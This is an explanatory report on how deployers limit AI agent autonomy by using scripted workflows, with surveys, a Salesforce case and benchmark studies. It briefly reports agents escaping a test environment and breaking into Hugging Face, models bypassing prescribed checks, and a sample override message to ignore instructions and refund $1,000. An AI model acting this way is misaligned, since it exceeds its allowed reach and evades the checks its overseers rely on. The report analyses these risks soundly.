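# Why organisations turn autonomous AI agents into scripted workflows, and what this shows about risky autonomy

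## What separates an agent, a workflow and a script

Large language models are programs that read and write text. Over the past few years, companies have connected them to other software so that they can also search a database, send an email or pay out money. Each connection is a *tool*, and each use of one is a *tool call*. An *agent* is a system in which a language model chooses its own next steps and tool calls while pursuing a goal. Many organisations that deploy AI agents write most of the steps in advance and leave the model only a few choices. This practice may delay the more dangerous kinds of AI autonomy or only change the form in which they arrive, depending on what the organisations fix and what they leave open.

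In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) still found no standard definition of "agent" as of September 2026. They compare two company definitions. OpenAI's describes a result, since it covers any system that independently accomplishes tasks for a user. Anthropic's depends on who directs the process, which is a mechanism, and the mechanism is what a deployer can change.

### Who chooses the next step

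Anthropic's December 2024 post, *Building effective agents*, defines a workflow as a system in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process. In a commentary with the same title, Willison welcomed the post because most people who say "agent" assume that everyone else shares their meaning.

The simplest workflow is a chain. For example, one model call drafts an outline, code checks it against certain criteria, and a second call writes the document. In routing, another common pattern, a model sorts each incoming message into a category and code starts the matching procedure. An agent runs in a loop instead. The model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again, until it treats the task as finished or reaches a stopping condition. The surrounding software is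 called the *scaffold*, and it consists of all the code, prompts, tools and rules that make a model do a job.

A *workflow* is a system in which code or a diagram written in advance fixes the order of steps, and a model may carry out some of them. A *script* is the part of a system whose next step follows from explicit rules, so the same input and state lead to the same step. Most workflows in this report are scripts in which a model carries out some of the steps.

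Some systems don't fit neatly into either category, workflow or agent. Anthropic's own list of workflow patterns includes one in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks nobody specified beforehand and hands them to other models, which is most of what an agent does. Chase (2024), in *What is a "cognitive architecture"?*, describes six levels. The first is fully hard-coded, the second makes a single model call, and the third chains several calls together. In these first three, the developer knows every step ahead of time. The fourth, a router, lets the model choose among branches. The fifth, a state machine, adds a loop, so the number of model calls has no inherent limit. The sixth is a system that can change its own prompts, tools or code.

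In *What is an AI agent?*, Ou (2026) distinguishes levels of autonomy by who decides a step's output, which step comes next, and which steps are available. Developers give the model control of a step's output with the first model call, of the next step when they add a router, and of the available steps only at the highest level. Ou places most production systems somewhere between a workflow and full autonomy.

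Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The vocabulary is still inconsistent, and "agency" is best avoided because its meaning varies between sources. Hugging Face's *What are agents?* uses it to mean the model's influence on program flow, while *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) uses it to mean the execution of a plan that someone else made. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses it to mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention, and treats that capacity as dependent on the available tools.

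*Autonomy* is a more useful term. It means how many consequential choices a system makes and carries out before a person or a fixed rule intervenes. Feng and colleagues define it a little differently, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and they grade it by whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their main point, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, holds under either definition. A very capable model has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The two definitions give different results for one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. Its autonomy may be high under their definition, but it makes almost no consequential choices, because a calculation changes nothing until somebody acts on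 it.

### One refund in three designs

Suppose a shop refunds damaged goods if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery. A customer contacts the shop 33 days after ordering a kettle, which took nine days to arrive. It came cracked, and she wants her sixty dollars back. She is entitled to the refund because only 24 days have passed since delivery.

In the pure script, she fills in a form that has no box for late parcels and picks "damaged" from a menu. Code subtracts the order date from today's date, gets 33 days, and sends a refusal. The programmer used the order date because it was the date in the database.

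In the workflow, the customer writes an ordinary email. One model step labels it a refund request, and another copies the order number and the reason into fixed fields. Code looks up the order, applies the date rule, and pays or refuses, and a last model step words the reply. She gets her money if the developers anticipated late delivery and wrote a branch for it. Otherwise she gets the same refusal, more kindly worded. The model steps can still matter a good deal. For example, if the code pays every recent claim labelled "damaged", the model step that assigns the label in effect decides the refund.

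In the agent design, the model receives the policy in plain language and a set of tools: look up an order, check the carrier's records, pay a refund, send a replacement, write to the customer, and pass the case to staff. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it requires judgement and involves exceptions. The model might check the carrier's records, count the days since delivery and pay the refund. It might ask for a photograph first, or offer a new kettle. It might also pay someone it shouldn't. The guide illustrates its safety checks with a message that tells the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000.

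| Decision | Script | Workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer wants | Customer, from a menu | Model, from a list of labels | Model |
| Which facts to look up | Programmer | Programmer | Model |
| Which step comes next | Programmer's rules | Programmer's rules, given the model's label | Model |
| Whether the policy allows a refund | Programmer's rule | Programmer's rule, on facts the model extracted | Model, reading the policy |
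| What the reply contains | Programmer's template | Model | Model |
| When the case is finished | Programmer | Programmer | Model, up to a step limit |
| Which actions exist at all | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer |

The late parcel is an *exception*, a case that the script does not cover and that must go to a person or another system. The script did not pass it on because it had no way to detect it. The script is also *brittle*, meaning that it fails sharply when inputs or surroundings move slightly outside what its designers provided for. A courier strike would produce hundreds of wrong refusals in a week, even if nobody changed the code.

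### Deterministic, predictable, reliable, correct

Hugging Face advises developers to code everything by hand if a fixed workflow fits all the queries they expect, and promises that the result will be "100% reliable". "Reliable" here covers several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

A system is *deterministic* if the same input and state always produce the same output. A system's *predictability* is how well a deployer can say in advance what it will do, including how it will fail. Its *reliability* is the probability that it works without failure over a stated period or number of runs under stated conditions. An output is *correct* if it meets the standard that applies to it, such as the shop's policy, the law or the facts.

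The refund script is deterministic, so anyone who has read it can predict exactly what it will do. It also wrongly refuses a refund to every customer whose parcel came late enough to matter. The script may well score 100% for reliability if only crashes count as failures, but the score drops with each of those late parcels if wrongful refusals count too. A reliability figure is therefore meaningless until someone defines failure. Hugging Face's promise is safe only because it assumes the workflow fits all queries, which is the hard part.

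A random process can be predictable in bulk. Suppose the model step in the workflow mislabels each email with probability 0.02, independently of the others. Over 10,000 emails, the expected number of errors is 200, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so about 95% of such batches will contain between 172 and 228 errors. The shop can plan for that many errors, but it can't tell a particular customer whether her email will be mislabelled. The range depends heavily on the independence assumption, which could fail if, for example, an unfamiliar product name made the model mislabel every email that mentions it.

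Determinism does not guarantee predictability. A set of several thousand rules, each overriding some of the others, always produces the same output from the same input, but even its maintainers may have to run it to find out what that output is.

*Verification* means checking whether an output or action is correct, by a test, a rule, another model or a person. It is easy for some outputs and hard for others. A rule can confirm that a refund does not exceed the price paid, but confirming that the kettle was cracked requires an inspection. *Accountability* concerns who must answer for the outcome. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, leaves that duty with the deploying organisation and its human overseers. It also acknowledges that the duty is harder to fulfil when actions emerge from interactions instead of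 fixed logic.

### Limits on order, reach, duration and consent

A script fixes the order of a system's steps. Deployers can also set other limits, and each can be used on its own. Permissions limit which accounts and files the system can access and whether it can change them or only read them. Sandboxes restrict its reach by confining it to a sealed-off computing environment. Deployers can also cap the number of steps or retries, or add approval steps, where the system must wait for a person's consent before it continues.

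IMDA separates reach from autonomy, but its category of autonomy covers both the written procedures an agent must follow and human involvement. A procedure takes a choice away from the model, while an approval step lets the model choose and gives a person a veto.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets users combine the limits in different ways. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one setting that controls what Codex can technically do and another that controls when it must ask for approval. In the standard combination, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. In another, it can only read files and never asks for approval. A third removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and OpenAI recommends against it. None of these settings fixes the order of Codex's steps. Another option sends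 approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. This is verification by a model rather than an approval step, because no person has consented.

The shop could build its refund agent on the same lines, letting it choose its own steps, up to ten per case, and giving it a refund tool that rejects anything above $100. OpenAI would also have the agent hand the case to staff after repeated failures, and have people oversee large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. People worry less than they might about the reverse arrangement, in which a system has little freedom but broad access. A scripted nightly job that pays out all approved refunds cannot choose the order of its steps, but it has full access to the company's bank account, so one programming error can pay every customer twice.

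### Cases that strain the definitions

Some agents write their own script and then run it. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an essay on the Hugging Face site, calls the plan a workflow written by an AI for a single task if the system follows it without deviation, and calls the system agentic if the plan can change midway. That correctly describes how the system runs, but for autonomy it matters more whether anyone checks the plan before it starts. If no person or rule checks it, the model has made all the consequential choices, even if the software then executes them deterministically. If a person reads and approves the plan, the system has much less autonomy, even though the code is the same.

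A fixed workflow can also contain one very open-ended step. Suppose a workflow has three steps: receive the complaint, resolve it, and file the record. If a model with a dozen tools handles the second step, the system is a workflow with an agent inside it, and the list of steps shows almost nothing about its autonomy. It makes sense to measure that autonomy at the least constrained step. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes a milder version of this arrangement as common in business, where simple refunds follow a script and an agent handles the rest.

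Some vendors sell a product as an agent although it only follows rules. It may have several "roles" that exchange messages, retry and vote, but if a developer could list every branch and stopping point beforehand, it is a script, or a workflow if models fill in some of the steps. The label is not necessarily dishonest, since programmers used "agent" for rule-following software long before language models, and IMDA notes that such agents still exist. A buyer can test the product by giving it a case that nobody planned for and checking whether the sequence of steps changes to suit it.

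Software that only follows rules has a long history under other names. An *expert system*, for example, is a program that applies if-then rules to reach a decision or recommendation. Its builders interview human specialists and write down what they know as rules, which the program chains together for each new case.

A *rules engine* is software that stores business rules separately from the main program and applies them to each case. OpenAI compares the rules engines that banks use against payment fraud to a checklist that flags any transaction meeting preset criteria.

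*Robotic process automation* (RPA) is software that repeats a fixed series of clicks, keystrokes and data transfers in existing applications. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) notes that RPA works with interfaces that stay relatively stable.

### Retreat and risky autonomy

A deployer *retreats* when it gives a system less autonomy than it earlier gave or announced. A shop has retreated if it let its agent pay refunds alone in March and requires a clerk's approval in June, but not if it required approval from the start. The two cases look similar by June and are easy to confuse, because the standard advice is to begin with little autonomy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells developers to start with workflows and move to agents only when a task requires it, and Anthropic gave similar advice in 2024. A survey that finds scripted workflows everywhere may therefore have found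 companies that followed this advice and never moved to agents. To show that a company retreated, a study needs evidence from two dates.

*Risky autonomy* means AI systems carrying out long series of consequential actions that people cannot check or reverse in time. The refund agent with its $100 cap falls well short of that. An agent that spent a weekend rewriting and releasing the shop's payment software, when nobody would read the changes until Monday, would come much closer. Step limits shorten the series, limits on reach reduce the consequences, and approval steps make the system wait while somebody checks. A script moves much of the checking to before the run, when people have time to read the steps. The benefit depends on how much of the work the script controls and how much it leaves to the model steps inside it.

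## How much autonomy deployers allow

Most of the published evidence on deployed agents was collected at a single point in time, so it can't show whether organisations reduced their agents' autonomy or limited it from the start. Some of it also counts scripted workflows as agents.

### Inside the systems in use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that organisations were using or piloting between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 development teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and ran a 47-question online survey of people who build agents. Of the 306 responses, they kept the 86 from people whose systems were in production (live use) or in a pilot.

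In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, which helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each task but can't change the sequence. Some of the pipelines were still complex, with more than 20 subtasks. Only one team let its model explore without a set path. That model worked in a sandbox, and automated tests checked its work before any of it reached live systems.

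Of the 60 people who answered the survey's question about step counts, 68% said their system runs at most about 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. If the 60 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure would be about 56% to 80%. The remaining systems, roughly 19 of the 60, run for more than 10 steps and matter most for risky autonomy.

The number of steps a system takes is a rough measure of its autonomy, because a single payment commits a company in a way that ten database searches don't. Many of the teams also limited what their systems could access. One company's agent for investigating faults in live software has read-only access and writes bug reports for engineers to act on. Customer-facing systems had some of the tightest controls, including fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps. Many of these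 systems therefore probably have less autonomy than their step counts suggest.

None of this shows that organisations first gave agents more autonomy and then reduced it. Pan and colleagues compare the deployed systems with research prototypes, which ran many more steps, and suggest that developers explore autonomy aggressively and then restrict it for deployment. That may well happen, but the comparison is between different systems, and nobody followed one system from prototype to live use. The interviews fit better with autonomy being limited from the start, because teams described building the agent around an existing business process. Two teams did report a change over time, but they moved from a ready-made software framework to their own code, which may leave the model with as much freedom as before.

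The sample is also biased. The researchers began with teams in their own professional network and found others through them. They also advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit on agents, through an online course, and on social media. People who attend a summit on agents are probably keener on them than people at the average company, so the average company probably allows agents even less autonomy. The study also looked for deployments that worked, so it would miss a company that gave an agent broad autonomy, regretted it and switched it off. A company that rebuilt its agent as a workflow would look the same as one that had started with a workflow.

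The figures are also old for this field. When the interviews took place, the teams' best models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and much stronger models are now available. Pan and colleagues offer the results as qualitative evidence of how developers think, and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

A smaller study from May 2026 is more recent but covers only software development. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. They graded each company from 0 to 5 by the most advanced practice in its regular work. At Level 1, assistants help a programmer. At Level 2, agents do a bounded task such as reviewing code, and at Level 3, people direct several agents across phases of development. At Level 4, agents would write complete programs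 from a general description. Seven companies were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and one at Level 3, so none had reached Level 4.

Four of the 12 had given agents more autonomy in experiments than in production. One of them, which works under safety regulation, had built a set of agents that break down possible malfunctions, rate their severity and draw up a table of requirements. It kept the system experimental from the start, because safety work requires documented limits on how a tool behaves and the company couldn't supply them for a model.

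Twelve companies are too few to establish a rate, and the researchers recruited them through networks that favour people who already know AI. The result is still informative because every Level 2 company had a person verify the output, and one required two reviewers, even though one would expect deployers to be most relaxed in software, where programs can be compiled and tested. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues also found benefits at Level 2. One company's code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

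### What the large surveys count

Surveys of executives cover many more companies, but they ask vaguer questions. *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (HFS Research, 2026) asked 505 decision-makers at very large companies about their most advanced agent. It reports that 60% of these agents perform simple, rules-based tasks and that 16% of companies have deployed one across the enterprise. HFS Research ran the survey with Infosys, an IT services company that stands to gain if companies follow the report's advice to redesign their workflows.

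The 60% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the survey's answers mentioned rules. HFS Research added the 29% who said that their best agent "executes one task", such as generating a report, to the 31% who said that it "handles multi-step logic", such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval. A script could do either job, but so could an agent that chose its own steps. The report is also inconsistent, because it counts multi-step logic as simple here but elsewhere treats it as a sign that a company has moved beyond simple automation. Another 13% said that their best agent sets goals and changes its plans, and 7% said that it coordinates work with little human involvement, so about a fifth of these companies claim at least one fairly autonomous system.

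The 16% figure measures how widely organisations use agents, not how much autonomy they allow them. Enterprise-wide use would include a scripted expenses assistant that every employee uses but exclude a highly autonomous agent used in only one department. Deloitte reports a similar figure, 15%, for companies with scaled adoption of multiple coordinated agents, but it measures something different, and the match may be a coincidence.

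HFS Research also sorts the companies it surveyed into four stages of maturity. In the top stage, 45% say that their best agent sets goals and replans, against 6% in the bottom stage. Some of this difference follows from the definition, because HFS Research describes the top stage partly by companies' comfort with autonomous decisions. That stage also contains only about 30 companies. HFS Research surveyed companies at a single point in time, so the results don't show whether companies allow more autonomy as they learn to trust agents.

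Journalists have already used these levels as evidence of a trend. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), published that September, cites the 60% in a story about companies restricting their agents. The story opens with the July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The HFS survey is a single measurement from earlier in the year, so it can't show that companies tightened restrictions in response. Executives may well have become more nervous after the incident, and several people in the story recommend narrower agents.

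An older survey suggests that companies had given agents little autonomy to begin with. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services questioned 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, in a survey sponsored by Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business. Agents of this kind were new to most companies at the time, so a company that supervised its agents had probably never left them unsupervised.

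Other figures point towards more autonomy. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which more than half said that their AI can act on its own. This figure deserves the same suspicion as the HFS one, because "act on its own" could describe a system that changes a customer's contract, one that files an email, or a scripted nightly job. The 87% in the title is perhaps more informative, since it suggests that many companies gave their AI some independence before they were happy with their controls.

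### Scripts counted as agents

Some of the systems in these surveys are not agents. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) found that 51% of respondents reported AI agents in production, but only 24% had a system that met its test for a true agent. If both shares refer to all respondents, more than half of the companies that reported agents had none that met the test. ChapsVision sells software in this market and has some reason to choose a test that its rivals' products fail, so the exact gap means little.

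VentureBeat, a technology news site, has asked companies what share of their "agents" carry out multi-step work alone. In June 2026, 71% put it at a quarter or less, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that in the next wave, a month later, only 35% of 107 companies put the share between 1% and 25%, while 47% put it between 26% and 50%. The change more likely comes from different people answering, or from people understanding the question differently, because companies can't rebuild their software that fast. In both waves, most companies said that the majority of their "agents" were simpler than this, and in the later one only 16% put the share that work alone above half.

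Relabelling can produce false trends in both directions. When a company renames its chatbots "agents", the reported number of agents rises even though no system has gained autonomy. If a later survey uses a stricter definition, the number falls without any company having restricted its systems.

### A fall in the summer of 2026

Another VentureBeat series comes closer to measuring change because it repeated much the same question in June, July and August 2026. VentureBeat asked companies whether they would let an autonomous agent put a code or system change into production on automated test results alone, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the last two waves for organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that already allowed this for some changes, or were building towards it within a year, fell from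 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* reports the June wave's results as shares of all respondents, including those with no autonomous agents. The August results are available both for all respondents and for only those with autonomous agents, so June and August can be compared using the all-respondent figures.

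| Answer | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents: already allow it | 34% | – | 27% |
| All respondents: building towards it | 33% | – | 20% |
| All respondents: rule it out for now | 22% | – | 35% |
| Agent deployers: allow it or building towards it | – | 75% | 56% |
| Agent deployers: expect to keep human approval | – | 20% | 42% |

In June, 66% of respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, 22% ruled them out, and 12% gave some other answer. If none of that 12% had autonomous agents, the share among deployers was 66/88, or 75%, the same as in July. If some had agents but were unsure, the share was a little lower. So July doesn't look unusually high, and the fall seems to have come between July and August.

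Most of the fall between June and August was in the share of respondents building towards allowing unreviewed changes, which dropped by 13 points, or about two and a half standard errors. The share already allowing them went from 34% to 27%. With samples of 157 and 140, the standard error of that difference is about 5.3 points, so the drop could easily be chance. Shelving a plan counts as a retreat only if the company had announced it, and a survey answer is hardly an announcement. Even after the fall, about a third of the companies with autonomous agents let some low-risk changes through without review.

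These calculations assume random samples, but VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, with a separate group in each wave. Final decision-makers on AI purchases also rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. Plumb checks the effect of this change by looking at the final decision-makers alone, and among those with autonomous agents the share fell from 88% to 61%. They were more permissive than deployers as a whole in both months, so having more of them in August should have raised the overall figure and can't explain the drop.

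Unmeasured differences between the groups surveyed could still explain the change. Other answers in the series shifted faster than companies usually change. The share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July, from 5%. It seems more likely that each wave reached a somewhat different group of companies than that a few hundred companies became more trusting in July and less trusting in August.

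If the fall is real, its cause is unclear. The Hugging Face break-in in July fits the timing, but nothing in the figures links the two. Companies' own failures are another possible cause. Among companies that test their agents before release, the share that had seen an agent pass the tests and then fail a customer within the past year rose from half in June to 61% in August. But in July the companies with such failures were the most likely to be removing people from the process, which suggests that the failures had not made them more cautious. VentureBeat concludes that failure speeds up the move to autonomy. A simpler explanation is that companies that give agents more freedom have more failures to report.

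So the series is modest evidence that some companies became more cautious about one particular freedom. It does not yet show that they took that freedom away from systems that had it. Showing that would require questioning the same companies twice.

### Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, is the clearest candidate for a named company that has retreated from autonomy. Its main AI product, Agentforce, lets businesses build agents for jobs such as customer service. For about a year its chief executive, Marc Benioff, promoted Agentforce as a way to save money by automating work with language models. But in December 2025, The Information reported that executives had begun telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on those models.

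Salesforce was turning to simple rule-based automation for Agentforce and limiting generative AI in certain uses, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing at Salesforce. Her reasons were the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore some instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when a user asked a distracting question.

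The standard example is a minor failure at Vivint, a home-security company. Vivint had reportedly instructed its Agentforce agent to send customers a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't send one. Vivint and Salesforce then added a fixed trigger that sends the survey every time. The fix makes sense because sending a survey after every conversation requires no judgement, and a line of code does it better than a model.

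Salesforce denied that it had lost trust in the models. A spokesperson said the company was being more intentional about how it used them and was not backtracking. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company wanted greater control over how agents behave in real businesses, and that it had held from the start that a model alone was not enough. He described a hybrid approach, using a feature called Agent Script, in which the model handles the conversation and fixed logic carries out the business process. At Adecco, a recruitment company, agents interview job candidates in natural language, but the underlying qualification process has to follow its steps exactly.

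The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Salesforce's critics and its spokespeople disagree about trust, but whether a company has retreated from autonomy depends on what it lets the system do, and on that they nearly agree. Thattai told Morgan that models reason less consistently as processes grow more complex, and that Salesforce had learned this from working with customers. A company that responds by moving steps from the model into code gives the model less autonomy over those steps, whether it describes the change as control or as doubt about the model.

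Some of the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. Parulekar works in product marketing, and Salesforce was by then selling a product that fixed the problem she described, so her remark was partly an admission and partly a sales pitch. Thattai had the opposite incentive, since investors and customers had heard for a year that the models were the point of Agentforce. Salesforce is also mainly a vendor. When it adds a way to script an agent, its customers can use the feature or ignore it, and only those who stop using the model for a step have retreated from autonomy.

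On this reading, Vivint did retreat, but only on a single step of little consequence. Salesforce's change of message is a retreat from what it had announced, at least in emphasis. Neither amounts to abandoning agents. Morgan reports that more than 18,500 customers were adopting or deploying Agentforce soon after the controversy, and The Decoder put the product on course for over $500 million in annual sales. Many of those customers were new and would have had the scripting tools from the start, so their scripted agents show restraint rather than retreat. The size of the retreat depends on how many older customers scripted steps they had once left to the model.

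## How a scripted workflow constrains a model

Developers usually lay out a scripted workflow as a *graph*. Each *node* is a task, such as collecting an order number, and each *edge* is a permitted move from one task to the next. A program called a *finite state machine* tracks which node the conversation has reached, carries out that node's task, and then follows one of the edges leading out of it. If no edge leads from "collect details" to "pay", the system cannot go straight from one to the other, whatever is said in the conversation.

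The state machine also stores the facts gathered so far, such as the order number, in named variables, which keep their values however long the conversation gets. It needs them because a language model has no memory between calls. The model's only information about a case is in its *context*, the text that the scaffold sends it each time. In a long conversation, an early instruction can drop out of that text, or the model can miss it among later material.

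### The refund workflow as code

The shop's refund workflow fits in eleven lines. Each word in capitals before a colon is a node, and MODEL marks the work a language model does.

```
memory:  order = none, reason = none
COLLECT: MODEL fills in order and reason (damaged, unwanted or other)
         if either is missing: MODEL answers and asks for it; stay in COLLECT
CHECK:   record = look_up(order)
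         if record.customer is not the signed-in customer: go to STAFF
         if record.refunded or record.price > $100: go to STAFF
         if reason is not damaged or today - record.delivered > 30 days: go to REFUSE
PAY:     refund(order, record.price); record.refunded = yes
REPLY:   MODEL words the outcome; code checks the amount stated, then sends; end
REFUSE:  MODEL explains the refusal; code adds a link to STAFF, then sends; end
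STAFF:   a person takes over
```

Code determines which node runs next. It also checks the preconditions for a payment, fills in the refund tool's arguments from stored values, marks the order as refunded after each payment, and checks the reply before it goes out. The model interprets the customer's language, extracts two facts and drafts text. In a larger workflow, the model might also choose a branch, such as refund or delivery, but only from a list the developers wrote.

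The customer with the cracked kettle writes that order 4471 arrived broken and that she wants her money back. The model fills in "4471" and "damaged". Code finds that the order is hers, cost $60 and arrived 24 days ago, so it pays her $60 and records the refund. The model then writes her a polite message. The slow delivery doesn't affect the outcome this time because CHECK uses the delivery date.

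Suppose she leaves out the order number and asks whether the shop sells steel kettles. The model answers her, but the order variable is still empty, so the workflow stays in COLLECT and the model also asks for the number. She sends it, complains about the courier, and demands $90 for her trouble. An agent with an open-ended refund tool might pay it. In this workflow, the refund amount comes from the shop's records, so nothing she writes can change it.

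If the code is correct and the model can't reach the refund tool any other way, this workflow can't pay before checking the date, pay more than the price, refund a stranger's order or refund the same order twice. The model can still misread why the customer wants a refund. If she writes that the kettle is fine but the box was damaged and she has changed her mind, the model may record "damaged", and the code then pays a refund that the policy doesn't allow. If she writes that the kettle won't hold water, the model may record "other", and she gets a refusal. The code can check that the label is one of the three allowed, but not whether it is true. The model could also pick up the number of a different order she placed, or write a reply that states the right amount but also promises a free replacement.

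### Agent Graph and Agent Script

Salesforce built Agent Graph partly to handle customers who wander off topic. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui, who leads software engineering for Agentforce, calls this problem "goal drift" and gives the example of a home builder whose agent helps people fill in an inquiry form. If someone asks about the weather in Austin, the agent may answer and never return to the form. Agent Graph stores the goal and the current position outside the conversation, so the system can resume the form where it left off.

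In the earlier version of Agentforce, a model made every decision, and even a simple exchange took at least three model calls, according to Salesforce's guide for software architects. In the new version, generally available since February 2026, developers write the agent's behaviour in a language called Agent Script. A compiler turns the script into an Agent Graph. A state machine runs the graph and calls a model only where the script contains a prompt.

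Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage the product at Salesforce, place Agent Script at the top of six levels of control.

| Level | What the developer adds | Who controls the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions of jobs and actions | Model |
| 2 | Written instructions | Model, guided by the instructions |
| 3 | Company data to draw on | Model, with better information |
| 4 | Stored variables | Model, but code can hide an action until a variable has the right value |
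| 5 | Fixed sequences packaged as single actions | Model starts a sequence, code runs it |
| 6 | Agent Script | Code, with the model working inside the path |

The first three levels change only what the model reads, so they barely limit its autonomy. Level 4 is the first real constraint. Kharrat and van Leuken describe a troubleshooting agent that must retrieve the repair steps before it gives any advice. Telling the model to retrieve them first doesn't always work, so the developer makes the retrieval action available only while the variable for repair steps is empty, and the advice action only once it is full. The model then can't take the two actions in the wrong order.

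Salesforce's main example of Agent Script is a bank transfer. Code checks the account details, the transfer limit and the balance, and sets a variable to "true" only if every check succeeds. Until then, the transfer tool isn't on the list the model receives, so a customer can't talk the model into using it. When the tool appears, code fills in both accounts and the amount from stored variables. The model still handles the conversation. For example, if the amount is over the limit, it offers the customer a smaller transfer, several transfers or a call to support.

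The guide describes ways to get this wrong. If the developer lets the model set the variable that unlocks the tool, the lock depends on the model again. If the variable stays "true" after the action has run, the model may repeat the action indefinitely. Salesforce's documents are also inconsistent about whether instructions placed after the model's turn always run. Kharrat and van Leuken write that they do, but according to the architects' guide, the software skips them when an action displays its result directly to the user. If a bank put its final compliance check there, the software might sometimes skip it.

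Salesforce's performance claims warrant some caution because it sells the product. Mui reports better case resolution and customer satisfaction on Salesforce's help site but gives no figures, and the comparison is with a help centre that people browsed, not with an unscripted agent. Locking an agent into one stage limits which stage comes next and which tools the model has. The model still writes the reply, so it could discuss unapproved topics, which Kharrat and van Leuken call "mathematically impossible".

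OpenAI, like Salesforce, has used this design. Its *Node reference* describes Agent Builder, where developers connected model steps to if/else branches, loops, stored variables and approval steps on a visual canvas. OpenAI scheduled the product to shut down on November 30, 2026.

### Enforcing a procedure or just describing it

A developer could put the whole procedure in the prompt instead of using a state machine. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured how much reliability this loses in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* Their simulated user gives an agent a purchasing project whose steps depend on one another, then asks for steps out of order, cancels some and mentions finished ones again. Given only the conversation, a large open model, Qwen3-235B, completed 38% of projects without a mistake. An accurate checklist, updated every turn, raised that to 55%. Explicit directives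 such as "already done" raised it to 84%, and a gate outside the model that rejected forbidden actions raised it to 98%. In one run with the checklist, the model wrote that a step was marked as done and then did it again.

The 98% mostly reflects the gate's effect, since a program with no memory that attempted every request scored 99% behind it. The gate mattered less when the model reasoned before each turn, because directives then worked about as well as the gate. On a different test, agents had to recognise from ordinary text that the moment to act had come. The gate was sometimes wrong about this, and enforcing its decisions made a smaller model perform worse than it did with only the conversation. A gate therefore works best when software can check its records to determine whether an action is allowed, as it can with a delivery date.

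Customer-service tests suggest that most of the benefit of scripting comes when something goes wrong. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 703 simulated cases. One version put the whole procedure in the prompt, while the other used code to choose the next step from the tools' results. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or misplaced. When the customer supplied every detail and every tool worked, the two versions scored almost the same, 0.871 and 0.873. When a tool failed, the prompt version fell to 0.511, while the coded version scored 0.857. The researchers work at Observe.AI, which runs the coded design on more than 6,000 customer calls a day, so they had an interest in this result.

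A model can also reach the right answer without following the procedure. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four open models written business procedures, either whole or one step at a time. On a task that involved vetting business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the prescribed checks. Releasing one step at a time cut that share to 8% or less. Across twelve procedures, the step-by-step method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and lowered the raw accuracy of the three more capable models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on some branching procedures, where a model needed to look ahead and couldn't. Schabert and Peters also used a lenient measure of compliance, counting a run as compliant if it used at least half of the expected tools. When they required all of the tools, two of the four models complied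 slightly less often under the step-by-step method than when given the whole procedure.

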